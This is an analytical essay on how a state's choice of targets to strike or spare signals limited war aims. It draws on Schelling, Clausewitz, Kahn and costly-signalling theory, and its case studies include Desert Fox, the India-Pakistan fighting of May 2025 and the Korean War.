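# Target Choice as a Signal of Limited Military Aims

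## What does it mean to show limited aims by choosing targets?

A state that has been bombed by another's aircraft might retaliate against the airfield the raid came from or against the enemy's presidential palace. The two replies could use the same number of aircraft and kill the same number of people, yet the enemy would draw very different conclusions from them. Bombing the airfield is consistent with wanting the raids to stop, while bombing the palace suggests that the victim now wants the enemy's government gone.

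The damage from an attack changes what the enemy can do. The attack also gives the enemy information, which changes what it expects and so how hard it will fight. Target choice is the decision about what to hit and what to leave alone. Governments sometimes hit only a narrow set of targets so that the enemy will understand that their aims are limited.

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea much of its vocabulary in the 1960s. He observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a strong enough country can take or keep some things by force alone, regardless of what the enemy wants. It can repel, occupy or disarm. For everything else it has to bargain, which means getting the other side to prefer an outcome that both can accept. A raid on the airfield combines force and bargaining, since it wrecks the runway but spares a palace that the enemy could still lose. Schelling thought such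 messages were hard to send, and wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that in deterrence "the hardest part is communicating our own intentions." The messages were not always meant to reassure. As History News Network recounts, his answer to Soviet nuclear parity included graduated reprisals that would cause civilian pain and threaten more of it.

### Limited and unlimited aims

The distinction between large and small war aims goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose unfinished treatise *On War* is still the standard starting point. In a note in the book dated July 1827, he separated wars meant to overthrow the enemy, either by destroying him politically or by disarming him and dictating the peace, from wars meant only to make some conquests on the frontier, to keep or to trade away in a settlement. The British naval theorist Julian Corbett later called these unlimited and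 limited war. Clausewitz allowed that a war could pass from one kind to the other.

Air strikes do not occupy territory, so a slightly narrower definition of limited aims is more useful for them. Limited aims leave the enemy's government, territory and basic power intact, such as ending one weapons programme. Unlimited aims threaten the enemy's survival as a regime or as a power. Overthrow is the clearest example, and permanent subordination is another.

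Nuclear weapons made the old distinction urgent again. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer even a local attack with nuclear weapons. A group of American civilian writers thought this threat too large to be believable and too dangerous to carry out. *Limited Objectives* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) cites a November 1954 article by Bernard Brodie, a 1956 volume edited by William Kaufmann, and two 1957 books, one by Robert Osgood and one by Henry Kissinger. *The American Approach to Limited War* (Warrington, 1994) quotes Osgood's statement of the central claim: "The decisive limitation upon war is the limitation of the objectives of war."

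An attacker with narrow aims has good reason to show them to the enemy. Kissinger argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) that limited war is meant to affect the opponent's will, whereas total war is meant to overthrow its leaders. He thought a power with thermonuclear weapons was unlikely to surrender unconditionally without using them, and that no nation was likely to risk destruction unless it thought its survival was directly at stake. American diplomacy therefore had to make clear that the United States did not want unconditional surrender. Clausewitz had made the general point long before, in another passage that Warrington quotes, that the less you demand of an opponent, the less hard he will try to deny it to you.

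The same writers also considered what form limits could take. The simplest was geographical. According to Cannon (1989), in *The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63*, many learned from Korea not to cross parallels, a reference to the line of latitude that had divided the country. For Europe, where the armies would fight among cities, theorists instead considered limiting the types of target. They dropped the older idea of bombing cities wholesale and looked for gradations among targets that might limit the violence.

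### Why a small attack can have a large aim

The size of an attack does not always show how limited the attacker's aims are. Osgood's encyclopedia article *Limited War* defines a limited war as one that states fight both for ends far short of total subordination and with far less than their full resources. Linking ends to means in this way partly supports judging aims by the size of the attack, but Osgood saw that small means can serve total ends. His example was an insurgency, which uses small means to fight for control of a government.

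Stoker (2016), in *Everything You Think You Know About Limited War is Wrong*, goes further and argues that the definition should exclude means altogether. Nobody can say how little effort counts as limited, but it is usually possible to tell whether a state is trying to overthrow a government. By this test, the American war in Afghanistan began in 2001 with an unlimited aim, although the United States sent few ground troops at first, and the Gulf War of 1991 had a limited aim despite the enormous coalition. Stoker adds that Washington wavered at the end of the Gulf War, with calls for regime change. Aims can also change during a war. In Korea, the Truman administration adopted an unlimited objective on 9 September 1950 and returned to a limited one in May 1951. Stoker is right about the definition, and I think most readers of target lists would agree, but an enemy under attack has more difficulty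 judging the attacker's aims than a historian does.

 The enemy cannot look up the objective in an archive. It sees aircraft, craters and public statements, and has to work back from them.

The amount of force used is a poor starting point for judging a state's aims. Warrington's history of American wars describes how the United States used modest forces against Mexico in the nineteenth century and took more than half its land, although Clausewitz had expected ambitious aims to require large efforts. A Mexican government that inferred modest aims from the modest army would have been badly wrong. Even in a single raid, one missile aimed at a head of state serves an unlimited aim, while several hundred bombs dropped on the factories of one missile programme can serve a narrow one.

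The side under attack can also see the limits differently. Osgood points out that the Korean War was limited for Washington and Beijing but close to total for the two Korean governments, each of which could have ceased to exist. An attacker may sincerely want only to end a missile programme and still face a government that believes the missiles keep it in power.

### The four choices in a target list

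The composition of a target list is a better guide to military aims than the volume of attacks. Anyone who draws up such a list makes four choices.

The first is the class of target, meaning a category of things that can be attacked, such as air defences, energy sites, leaders or scientists. Class matters most because each class supports something different. Losing oil terminals deprives a country of income, while losing air defences leaves it exposed to further raids. But many targets serve several functions. A command bunker may direct both the army against foreign enemies and the security police against domestic ones, and bombing it cannot remove one function and leave the other.

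The attacker also chooses where to strike. A barracks near the border and a barracks in the capital may hold identical units, but losing the one in the capital exposes the government itself. The attacker must also choose how many sites to hit. An attacker who destroys one radar may only want a safe path to a nearby factory, but destroying every radar in the country makes a much larger campaign possible, whether or not the attacker plans one.

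Last, the attacker chooses whether the damage can be undone. An effect is reversible if it ends when the attacker stops, or if the victim can repair it within hours or days. A power cut that lasts an evening leaves the enemy's grid intact, but destroying large transformers may leave the enemy short of electricity for much longer, even if the first night's blackout looks the same.

Target choice also includes what the attacker spares. A spared target is one that the attacker could have hit but chose not to, as when Israel left Iran's oil sites alone in October 2024. If a palace is beyond the range of the attacker's aircraft, the enemy learns nothing about the attacker's aims from its survival.

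### Escalation and Kahn's ladder

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or scope. Its best-known account is *On Escalation* (1965), by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn describes a "competition in risk-taking" in which either side could usually win by raising its effort, provided that the other did not match the increase. A state holds back mainly because it fears the enemy's reaction, and less because of the burden of the step itself.

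Kahn arranged the possible steps as an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts ordered from mild to extreme, with 44 rungs divided by six thresholds. The lowest rung, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The highest is "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thought and warned against using it as a template for every crisis. Many paths led from a small crisis to all-out war, and no state had to follow any of them to the end.

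According to the same article, a state is especially likely to escalate when its existence is threatened, because backing down then looks more dangerous than moving up the escalation ladder. A government that mistakes a narrow raid for an attempt to overthrow it has the same reason to escalate. But a rung on the ladder measures how dangerous an act is, and two similarly violent acts, such as bombing the airfield and bombing the palace, can have quite different purposes.

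Michael Krepon, writing on Arms Control Wonk (2009), objected more broadly that Cold War work on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. The objection also applies, though less strongly, to conventional raids. An attacker can show limited aims through its choice of targets only if enemy leaders are calm enough to study that choice, and they may be in a shelter with damaged communications.

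### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis supplied the terms for asking how much an enemy should believe. His 1970 book distinguished signals from indices (Snyder 2000, in *Robert Jervis*). Signals are acts or statements that a state intends others to read, and a dishonest state can often send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are evidence that observers trust because faking it would require too great a sacrifice, or because it is too closely tied to what the state is. Yarhi-Milo writes that an action requiring no sacrifice could come equally from an actor with benign or malign intentions, so it gives no credible information about what the actor will do.

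Target choice is partly a signal and partly an index of the attacker's aims. It is a signal to the extent that the attacker picks targets to influence what the enemy believes. This signal can mislead, because an attacker with large aims can spare the palace on the first night to make the government feel safe. Target choice also works as an index to the extent that the attacker's aims determine the targets. Aircraft and missiles are scarce, so sending them to an airfield leaves fewer for other targets that night, and the destruction is real whatever the attacker says about it. A state that wants to end a missile programme has to hit missile factories sooner or later, and a state that wants to bring down a government will find it hard to do so without hitting the forces that protect it.

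A government's stated aims and its choice of targets can suggest opposite conclusions about its intentions, as they did in Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. The operation used about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon's overview, *Operation Desert Fox*, listed narrow goals: to degrade Saddam Hussein's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, to reduce the threat to Iraq's neighbours, and to show the consequences of breaking international obligations. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the United States was not trying to destabilise the regime.

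The target list covered more than those words suggested. The British government linked 30 of the sites to Iraq's weapons programmes. The others included 27 air-defence targets, 20 command and communications targets, ten Republican Guard targets, and six airfields, some of which housed helicopters that the regime used for internal repression. The Independent inferred from the targeting of military units and communications in the south that Washington and London thought a revolt possible. The Washington Institute concluded that weakening the regime's hold on power had been one of several unstated goals. The Council on Foreign Relations later described the operation as punishment of the regime, with targets that were not mainly related to weapons of mass destruction.

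These observers gave the targets more weight than the official denial, as one would expect from Jervis's distinction. But they were Western analysts, and their readings do not establish what Baghdad believed. A government being bombed may well be more suspicious than an outsider. Jervis's later work on perception, in Snyder's summary, found that leaders tend to see what they expect to see and to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause. If that is right, a government whose bunker is hit will often assume the worst motive, whatever the attacker's actual reason.

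### AI projects as targets

The same problem would arise if a state attacked a rival's work on artificial intelligence. Such work depends on AI clusters, large groups of linked AI chips in one or more data centres that train or run models. The chips are made in semiconductor factories called chip fabs. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A state might want to stop a rival's project because it fears that the finished system would give the rival a lasting military or economic lead, or that the rival would lose control of it. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Stopping a single project seems a limited aim, like ending one weapons programme, but a rival that expects its future power to rest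 on AI may see little difference between losing the project and being kept weak permanently. An attacker with either aim might also strike the same building first.

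## Why should an enemy believe that restraint means limited aims?

When a government's palace survives a night of bombing, the attacker may have no wish to overthrow the government, or may want to overthrow it and have spared the palace for some other reason. The palace's survival is evidence of limited aims only if an attacker seeking overthrow would have been less likely to spare it.

### Costly signals and reassurance

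A costly signal is an act that one kind of actor can take more easily than another, so observers can use it to tell the two apart. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to do what they said, usually from an angry public at home. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

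Sparing a target can signal limited aims by sinking costs or by tying a government's hands. An air force that leaves the enemy's air defences alone flies at greater risk and may lose aircraft as a result, which is a sunk cost. A government that announces it will not attack the enemy's army ties its hands to some extent, because it will look dishonest if it bombs a barracks the next day. This constraint is probably weak, because voters may punish a leader who threatens and then backs down, but they seldom punish one who hits an enemy harder than promised.

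In Fearon's account, leaders want to show how much they care about an issue. An attacker with limited aims must also show that it wants little beyond that issue, and heavy sacrifices alone will not show this. If an attacker loses fifty aircraft in a raid, the losses prove that it badly wants something, but not what it wants.

Andrew Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. In a bombing campaign, an attacker with limited aims loses little by sparing the enemy leader's palace, because it expects to live with the enemy government afterwards. An attacker bent on overthrow may lose its best chance of catching the leadership by surprise. The larger the gap between those losses, the more the enemy can learn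 from the palace's survival.

### A worked example

Suppose that before the raid the government thinks the attacker is equally likely to have limited or unlimited aims. It puts the probability that an attacker with limited aims would spare the palace at 0.9, because stray bombs or bad maps could still lead to a hit. It puts the probability that one with unlimited aims would spare the palace on the first night at 0.6, perhaps because the building is well defended or probably empty.

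Now imagine 200 such raids, half by each kind of attacker. The limited attackers spare the palace 90 times and the unlimited attackers 60 times. Of the 150 palaces still standing, limited attackers account for 90, so the government's belief in limited aims should rise to 90/150, or 0.6. This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

belief after sparing = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

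If an unlimited attacker would have spared the palace with probability only 0.1, the same calculation gives 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The limited attacker behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the government thinks an unlimited attacker would have done.

The enemy's starting belief also matters. A government that starts at 0.2, because it has long regarded the attacker as a mortal enemy, moves only to 0.27 in the weak case and 0.69 in the strong one. Five independent acts of restraint, each as weak as the first example, would together raise belief from 0.5 to 0.88. But a single order from the top may have protected five ministries, in which case the enemy should count them as one piece of evidence.

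A single hit can undo all of this. Suppose the enemy puts the probability that the attacker's aims are limited at 0.9, and on the second night a missile strikes the bunker where the cabinet is meeting. An unlimited attacker might do this with probability 0.5, and a limited one might do it by mistake with probability 0.02. The enemy's belief in limited aims then falls to about 0.26. If a limited attacker would never hit the bunker, even by accident, that belief falls to zero, whatever the attacker had spared before.

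Bombing a cabinet changes the enemy's belief more than sparing it does, because attackers with limited aims and those with wider aims both often spare targets, but only the latter have much reason to bomb a cabinet. A strike is weaker evidence of wider aims if the attacker is known for poor aim. If limited attackers hit the bunker by accident with probability 0.1, the enemy's belief that the attacker's aims are limited falls only to 0.64. An air force known for precision will have more trouble persuading anyone that the strike was an accident.

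### Other reasons for holding back

The enemy also has to consider reasons other than limited aims why the attacker might have spared the target. Each reason changes the probability that an attacker with unlimited aims would have spared it too. The table compares these reasons using invented numbers, and each row starts from a 0.5 probability that the attacker's aims are limited. In the rows on capability, allies and law, the obstacle stops both kinds of attacker when it is present. When it is absent, a limited attacker spares the target with probability 0.9 and an unlimited attacker does so with probability 0.1.

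| What the enemy suspects | Limited attacker spares | Unlimited attacker spares | Belief in limited aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker's aims matter | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Even chance that the attacker could not hit the target | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| An unlimited attacker might well strike later | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% chance that an ally forbade the strike | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
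| 90% chance that legal rules blocked the strike | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| An unlimited attacker wants to use the target after the war | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The simplest explanation for restraint is that the attacker lacks the capability to do more. The enemy can rarely rule this out, because states hide how many missiles they have left. When missiles are scarce, the enemy can learn more about the attacker's aims from the targets hit and less from those left alone.

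A plan to strike later is harder to detect. An attacker that wants to overthrow a government may begin with radars and missile batteries, then strike the palace once its aircraft can fly safely. Such a plan becomes easier to detect as time passes. If the air defences are gone and the palace still stands a week later, the probability that an unlimited attacker would have held off might drop from 0.6 to 0.1, which would raise the enemy's belief in limited aims from 0.6 to 0.9. But the enemy usually has to choose its response long before then.

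When an ally presses an attacker to hold back, as the United States pressed Israel in 2024, restraint is better evidence of the ally's wishes than of the attacker's. The enemy also has to judge how long the pressure will last. Restraint may also reflect legal obligations. The law of armed conflict protects hospitals whatever the purpose of the war, and a state can obey it while trying to overthrow a government. Sparing a barracks that the attacker could lawfully have bombed is therefore better evidence of its aims than sparing a hospital, which reveals very little.

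Restraint can even be evidence of unlimited aims when the attacker has an economic interest in sparing the target. A state that fears a jump in oil prices has reason to leave an export terminal alone whatever its war aims, which may apply to the oil terminal spared at Kharg Island in 2026. A state that plans to install a friendly government has a further reason, because the new government will need the revenue. In that case an intact terminal is very slightly more likely under unlimited aims than under limited ones, and the enemy's belief that the aims are limited falls below 0.5.

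An attacker that wants to show that its aims are limited would therefore do best to spare a target that it can plainly reach, may lawfully hit, has no commercial use for and would need to destroy to bring down the government. Few targets meet all four conditions, though the headquarters of the ruler's bodyguard might.

### Spared targets as hostages

Sparing a target that meets all those conditions may still frighten the enemy as much as it reassures them. Schelling wrote that the power to hurt is most successful "when held in reserve". A government may make large concessions to save an oil terminal within range of the attacker's missiles, but it has no reason to make them once the terminal has burned down.

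A spared target becomes a hostage target when the attacker makes its safety depend on what the enemy does next. This gives an attacker a reason to spare what the enemy values most, whether the attacker's demands are large or small. A state that wants a province and a state that wants an end to border raids could both leave the same power station running and threaten to bomb it unless the enemy complies.

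The threat works only if the enemy believes that the attacker will destroy the power station if the enemy refuses and spare it if the enemy complies. The second belief depends on the attacker's aims. If the attacker means to overthrow the government anyway, compliance only delays this, and the government may prefer to fight while it still has electricity. So a hostage target is most useful to an attacker whose enemy already finds limited aims plausible. If the attacker made new demands after each concession, limited aims would soon seem less plausible.

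Schelling also pointed out that two sides may both be able to hurt each other, even though they cannot both overpower each other. The enemy may hold hostages of its own, and hurting it does little directly to reduce its ability to hurt back. Nuclear-armed neighbours are in this position from the first day of any fighting.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and India began by publicly describing what it had chosen not to hit. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province.

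Two of the Punjab targets, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, had long-standing links to the anti-Indian groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Muhammad. India had not attacked so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) treats the raid mainly as a coercive signal, because Pakistan had ample warning and had reportedly reduced the number of people at likely targets. By hitting the two towns, India showed that distance from Kashmir no longer protected such groups.

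At 1.44 that morning, India's Ministry of Defence called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" in *OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025) and said India had targeted no Pakistani military facilities. Deccan Herald reported that India's national security adviser told Washington the strikes had hit no civilian or economic targets either. India also sent Pakistan a direct message. According to The Morung Express' *Only talks with Pakistan will be on terror*, foreign minister S. Jaishankar later said it had offered Pakistan's military the option of "standing out and not interfering". By his account in IANS's *Op Sindoor timeline clear*, India sent the message 30 minutes after the strikes, so Pakistan had to make its first decisions without it.

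India seems to have lost aircraft because of this restraint. The Stimson Center found evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four Indian aircraft that night, and suggests that India's decision to attack only sites associated with militants may have contributed. *IAF Lost Fighter Jets to Pak Because of Political Leadership’s Constraints* (The Wire, 2025) reports that India's defence attaché in Indonesia said India lost aircraft only because its political leaders had put military sites and air defences off limits. The Indian embassy replied that the press had taken him out of context.

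If the attaché was right, the jets India lost were a sunk cost of its restraint, which ought to have made that restraint believable. An attacker planning a long war against Pakistan's armed forces would have had strong reasons to strike the air defences first. But Pakistan could see its own success in the air more easily than the orders that had made the Indian aircraft vulnerable, so it may have taken the losses as evidence of Indian weakness.

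An attacker's list of spared targets does not reassure an enemy that disputes which targets the attacker hit. In a statement from Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025), Pakistan's National Security Committee called the camps India said it had hit imaginary and accused India of deliberately attacking civilian areas, mosques and a hydropower project. It described the strikes as acts of war and authorised the armed forces to respond. Pakistan counted 40 dead civilians, while India counted more than 100 dead terrorists.

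The committee complained of violated sovereignty and dead civilians, but it did not accuse India of trying to overthrow the government or break up the country. Public statements are poor evidence of private beliefs, but Pakistan's leaders could well have accepted that India's aims were limited and still found them intolerable. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which drew on interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries, found that Pakistan viewed the strikes as escalatory regardless of intent. India wanted to establish that it could punish militant attacks by bombing Pakistan, and Pakistan had to fight back to prevent that precedent.

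The simple Bayesian account is incomplete. Belief in limited aims lowers an enemy's fear for its survival, which is one reason to escalate, but it does not weaken other reasons, such as revenge, public anger or the wish to deter the next raid.

The list of targets then grew. India reported Pakistani drone and missile attacks on 15 places during the night of 7-8 May, and on the morning of 8 May it attacked air-defence radars and systems in several parts of Pakistan. Indian officials said they had replied "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan publicly denied launching the attacks, so the Indian reply looked like unprovoked aggression to the Pakistani public. The Stimson Center notes that even Pakistanis who disbelieved the denial could doubt that the reply was equal, because Pakistan had allegedly aimed at fairly small cities while India hit Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's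 two largest.

The radar strikes, too, could have been a measured reply or preparation for something bigger, since every destroyed radar made it easier for Indian aircraft to attack Pakistan later. An air force that had just lost several jets also had its own reasons to want the radars gone. The enemy cannot tell from the damage which motive was behind the strikes, and in this case the bigger attack did come.

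Three days after advertising its restraint towards Pakistan's military, India made that military its main target. During the night of 9-10 May it struck at least eleven sites, including airbases, radar stations and command facilities. An Indian air marshal later said it had been time for a "strike where it would hurt". Pakistan fired drones and short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases.

The most alarming of the eleven sites was Nur Khan airbase, near Islamabad and close to the headquarters that manage Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A former Indian officer told McClafferty that the location was in a sense a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities. Pakistan could still have read the strike as a sign that India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear command.

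India's strike on Nur Khan was much weaker evidence of wider aims than the missile on the cabinet in the worked example. Even a state trying only to ground Pakistan's air force might bomb a large airbase, and the offices of the nuclear planners were over a kilometre away. The Stimson Center concludes that India kept some distance from the nuclear threshold, but that the data cannot show whether Pakistan understood this. Reuters reported early on 10 May that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal. Within about three hours, the defence minister denied that a meeting had been scheduled.

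Both sides kept to some limits throughout. Neither sent ground forces across the border to seize territory, and McClafferty notes that India took care not to mobilise its army in a way that threatened an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. There is also no evidence that piloted aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace. Both sides probably kept to that limit more because they feared air defences than because their aims were modest, so an enemy should infer little from it.

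Later on 10 May the two countries agreed to a ceasefire, after American officials had telephoned both. *Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar on the special discussion* (Jaishankar, 2025) says that India had told foreign governments it would keep hitting Pakistan's military until Pakistan asked it to stop through the military hotline. Pakistan could meet this narrow condition with a single call, and India could still threaten everything it had not yet bombed. The condition may have helped bring about the ceasefire, as may American pressure, the damage to the airbases and Pakistan's sense that it had hit back. The order of events is not enough to establish how much weight Pakistan's leaders gave to their view of India's aims.

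### Experiments on perceived aims

An experiment could separate influences that occurred together in the May fighting by changing only the target of an attack and then asking participants what they think the attacker wants. No published survey experiment or wargame appears to have done this directly.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two mechanisms of costly signalling. In Quek's experiments, all four could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Sparing air defences resembles an instalment cost because the attacker runs the same risk again each night, though India accepted that risk only on the first night.

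Yoder and Haynes (2020) used laboratory games to test Kydd's model of how states with benign intentions might build trust. Their participants did not choose targets or interpret an attack, so the results cannot supply the probabilities in the worked example. It is still a guess whether officials under attack would put the chance that an attacker with unlimited aims would spare a palace nearer to 0.6 or to 0.1.

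In a direct test, researchers would describe a raid to military officers or members of the public, keeping the deaths and repair costs the same and varying only whether the bombs hit an airfield or a ministry. They should ask separately what the attacker wants and how the victim should respond, because Pakistan's leaders may have judged India's aims correctly and still retaliated.

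## Which limits can an enemy recognise without being told?

India announced in May 2025 which targets it had spared, and Pakistan disputed this. Enemies expect each other to lie, so an attacker may do better to keep to a limit that the other side can see for itself in the pattern of attacks. Some limits are much easier to see than others, and Thomas Schelling began to study why by giving people puzzles.

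### Focal points

A couple who lose each other in a department store will often meet again without having arranged where. Each tries to think of a place that the other will think of too. Schelling (1980) called such a place a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A focal point is the solution people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to pick it. It is usually conspicuous and unique, so the lost-and-found counter would not help the couple if the store had several.

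Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 chose heads and six chose tails. He told others to meet a stranger in New York, without naming a place or an hour. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Schelling suspected that the station was popular because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which suggests that what seems obvious may vary from group to group.

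Both players wanted the same thing in those puzzles, but another puzzle was closer to war. Two commanders each wanted as much land as possible without a battle, and each had to send troops to a line on a map without talking to the other. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would fight. Twenty-eight respondents drew their line exactly along the river on the map. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings between them avoided a clash. The map also had roads, but neither commander could tell which one the other would choose. The river might leave one commander with the worse land, but holding out for a fairer line would have led to battle.

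Extra detail could hide a focal point. Schelling asked people to divide a $25 tax bill with a partner without talking. When they knew only that their incomes were $100 and $150, most split the bill in proportion to income, as $10 and $15. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most switched to equal halves. An attacker who spares some bridges but not others, or spares some only at certain times, runs a similar risk, because the enemy may notice only that bridges are being destroyed.

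### Laboratory tests

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the later experiments, most of which paid people real money. People find focal points easily when their interests are identical, but do much worse when each would prefer a different outcome.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) shows that a small difference in what two players stand to gain can disrupt their coordination. Each player chose X or Y, and both earned money only if they made the same choice. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two randomly paired players would match 64% of the time. In another version, one player earned $5.10 for matching on X and the other earned $5.10 for matching on Y, while the other payments stayed at $5. Only 52% chose X, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50%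 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

Focal points helped players more in a game that looked more like a division of territory. Two players claimed discs on a grid, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. The obvious solution was for each player to take the disc nearer to them. When their interests were identical, players earned 84% of the money available if nearness offered a clue and 47% if it did not. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, the figures were 65% and 49%. When they were worth 10 and 1, the figures were 37% and 35%, so the clue was almost useless.

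These results are discouraging, because belligerents disagree about far more than ten cents. Enemies also seldom know exactly how much the other side values a target, and Isoni and colleagues report that uncertainty about the other player's payments weakened the clue further. Pairs of people chose the focal option more often than individuals did, which is more hopeful because governments usually decide in groups.

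But in most of these games, strangers had only one chance to find a limit, and a player who missed it lost a few dollars. A belligerent that crosses a limit may lose cities, but it also has weeks to watch the enemy and correct a mistaken first guess. The experiments measure how easily people find a limit, but they reveal little about how well fear of reprisal keeps enemies within it.

### Limits of kind and limits of degree

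In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) applied the idea to the conduct of war. A salient threshold is a limit that both sides notice without discussion, such as a border, a river or the first use of a weapon. Schelling thought limits of kind, which separate all from none, were more likely to hold than limits of degree, which separate more from less.

An enemy can recognise a limit of kind, such as "no nuclear weapons", more easily than a limit of number. If a government decides to use ten nuclear weapons, the enemy has no reason to expect it to stop at ten. China could in principle have sent only two divisions to Korea, but after finding two, the Americans would have suspected that a third was nearby. Schelling also imagined an enemy officer who marks each bomb with a pin on a map. The officer will notice if all the pins stay on one side of a river for months, but will see a puzzling scatter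 if the attacker keeps south of an arbitrary line of its own.

An enemy can recognise a limit even if it makes no military sense. An airfield just north of the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, was hardly different from one just south of it. But a pilot can see a river from the air, and a commander can enforce a complete ban on a weapon more easily than a list of exempt buildings. Both sides will also notice a breach, and after the first one each will expect more breaches.

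By this reasoning, an attacker that wants the enemy to notice its restraint should spare a whole target class. The enemy can see that power stations are off limits if all of them are still running, but if the attacker destroys three and spares twenty, the enemy cannot tell whether it has finished or will strike the rest later.

An enemy that recognises such a rule can still believe that the attacker wants to destroy it. Schelling pointed out that the two sides in a limited war bargain over how they will fight as well as over the outcome. In the Second World War the main belligerents did not use poison gas against each other's armies, even while the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender.

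### What each side spared in Korea

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. An American-led United Nations force came to the South's defence, and China entered on the North's side that autumn. The fighting was fierce, but each side allowed the other sanctuaries, which are areas or types of target that a belligerent chooses not to attack.

American bombers stayed out of China, including the air bases in Manchuria from which enemy fighters flew. The communist side did not bomb the American bases in Japan or the port of Pusan, on which the UN army depended for supplies. It fired on American ships from the shore but did not attack them at sea. Neither side used nuclear weapons.

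Some of this restraint was less voluntary than it looked. Schelling cites the American strategist Morton Halperin, who found that China was willing to bomb South Korea, but only with aircraft based in North Korea. UN bombing kept the North Korean airfields largely unusable. Pusan therefore survived partly because China could not reach it under its own rule. The rule was still a restraint, and China had good reason to keep it, since raids on Pusan from Manchuria would have given the Americans a strong argument for bombing the Manchurian bases.

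The absence of nuclear attacks is also ambiguous. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), the United States used nuclear threats in Korea to try to make China stop fighting. Chinese leaders could reasonably have seen the unused weapons as pressure, much like the threat to a hostage target.

An order of November 1950 shows how strictly Washington treated the Yalu as a limit. General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, wanted to destroy the bridges that Chinese troops and supplies were crossing into Korea. Washington first suspended the raids and then allowed him to bomb only the Korean end of the bridges. It also told him to leave the dams and power plants on the river alone. To stay out of Chinese airspace, the bombers had to approach along awkward routes, under fire from guns on the Manchurian bank that they were not allowed to attack. The bombers brought down some of the spans, but the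 river soon froze and Chinese troops could walk across.

The order was a signal that required a sacrifice, since the crews ran extra risks and achieved less. It also used the border to divide a structure that crossed it, which was possible only because both governments already agreed where the border was.

### The hidden Soviet pilots

From November 1950, Soviet pilots based in Manchuria flew MiG-15 jet fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. Moscow put Chinese or North Korean markings on the jets and dressed the pilots in Chinese uniforms. It forbade them to fly over the sea or near the front, where the enemy might capture them. American intelligence knew the pilots were Soviet, partly from hearing them speak Russian on the radio, but Washington kept this secret.

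The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments were trying to keep the war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would have found it harder to back down once exposed. The secret lasted well beyond the war, and in 1966 Schelling still wrote that the Soviet Union had stayed out of the fighting, with a "possible exception" for some unacknowledged pilots.

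Carson's account complicates the theory of thresholds. "No Soviet forces" is a limit of kind, so under the theory the first Soviet pilot should have mattered as much as the first Chinese division. Soviet pilots did fight, and Washington knew, but the war did not spread, apparently because neither government had to admit the breach in public. A threshold may therefore depend on who else can see it being crossed. Exposure would not necessarily have widened the war, though, because the Truman administration badly wanted to avoid fighting the Soviet Union and might have resisted public pressure.

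### What the sanctuaries did not prevent

China entered the Korean War although the United States had spared Chinese territory. By then the American aim in Korea was unlimited. On 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. They crossed it within days, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu into Korea later that month.

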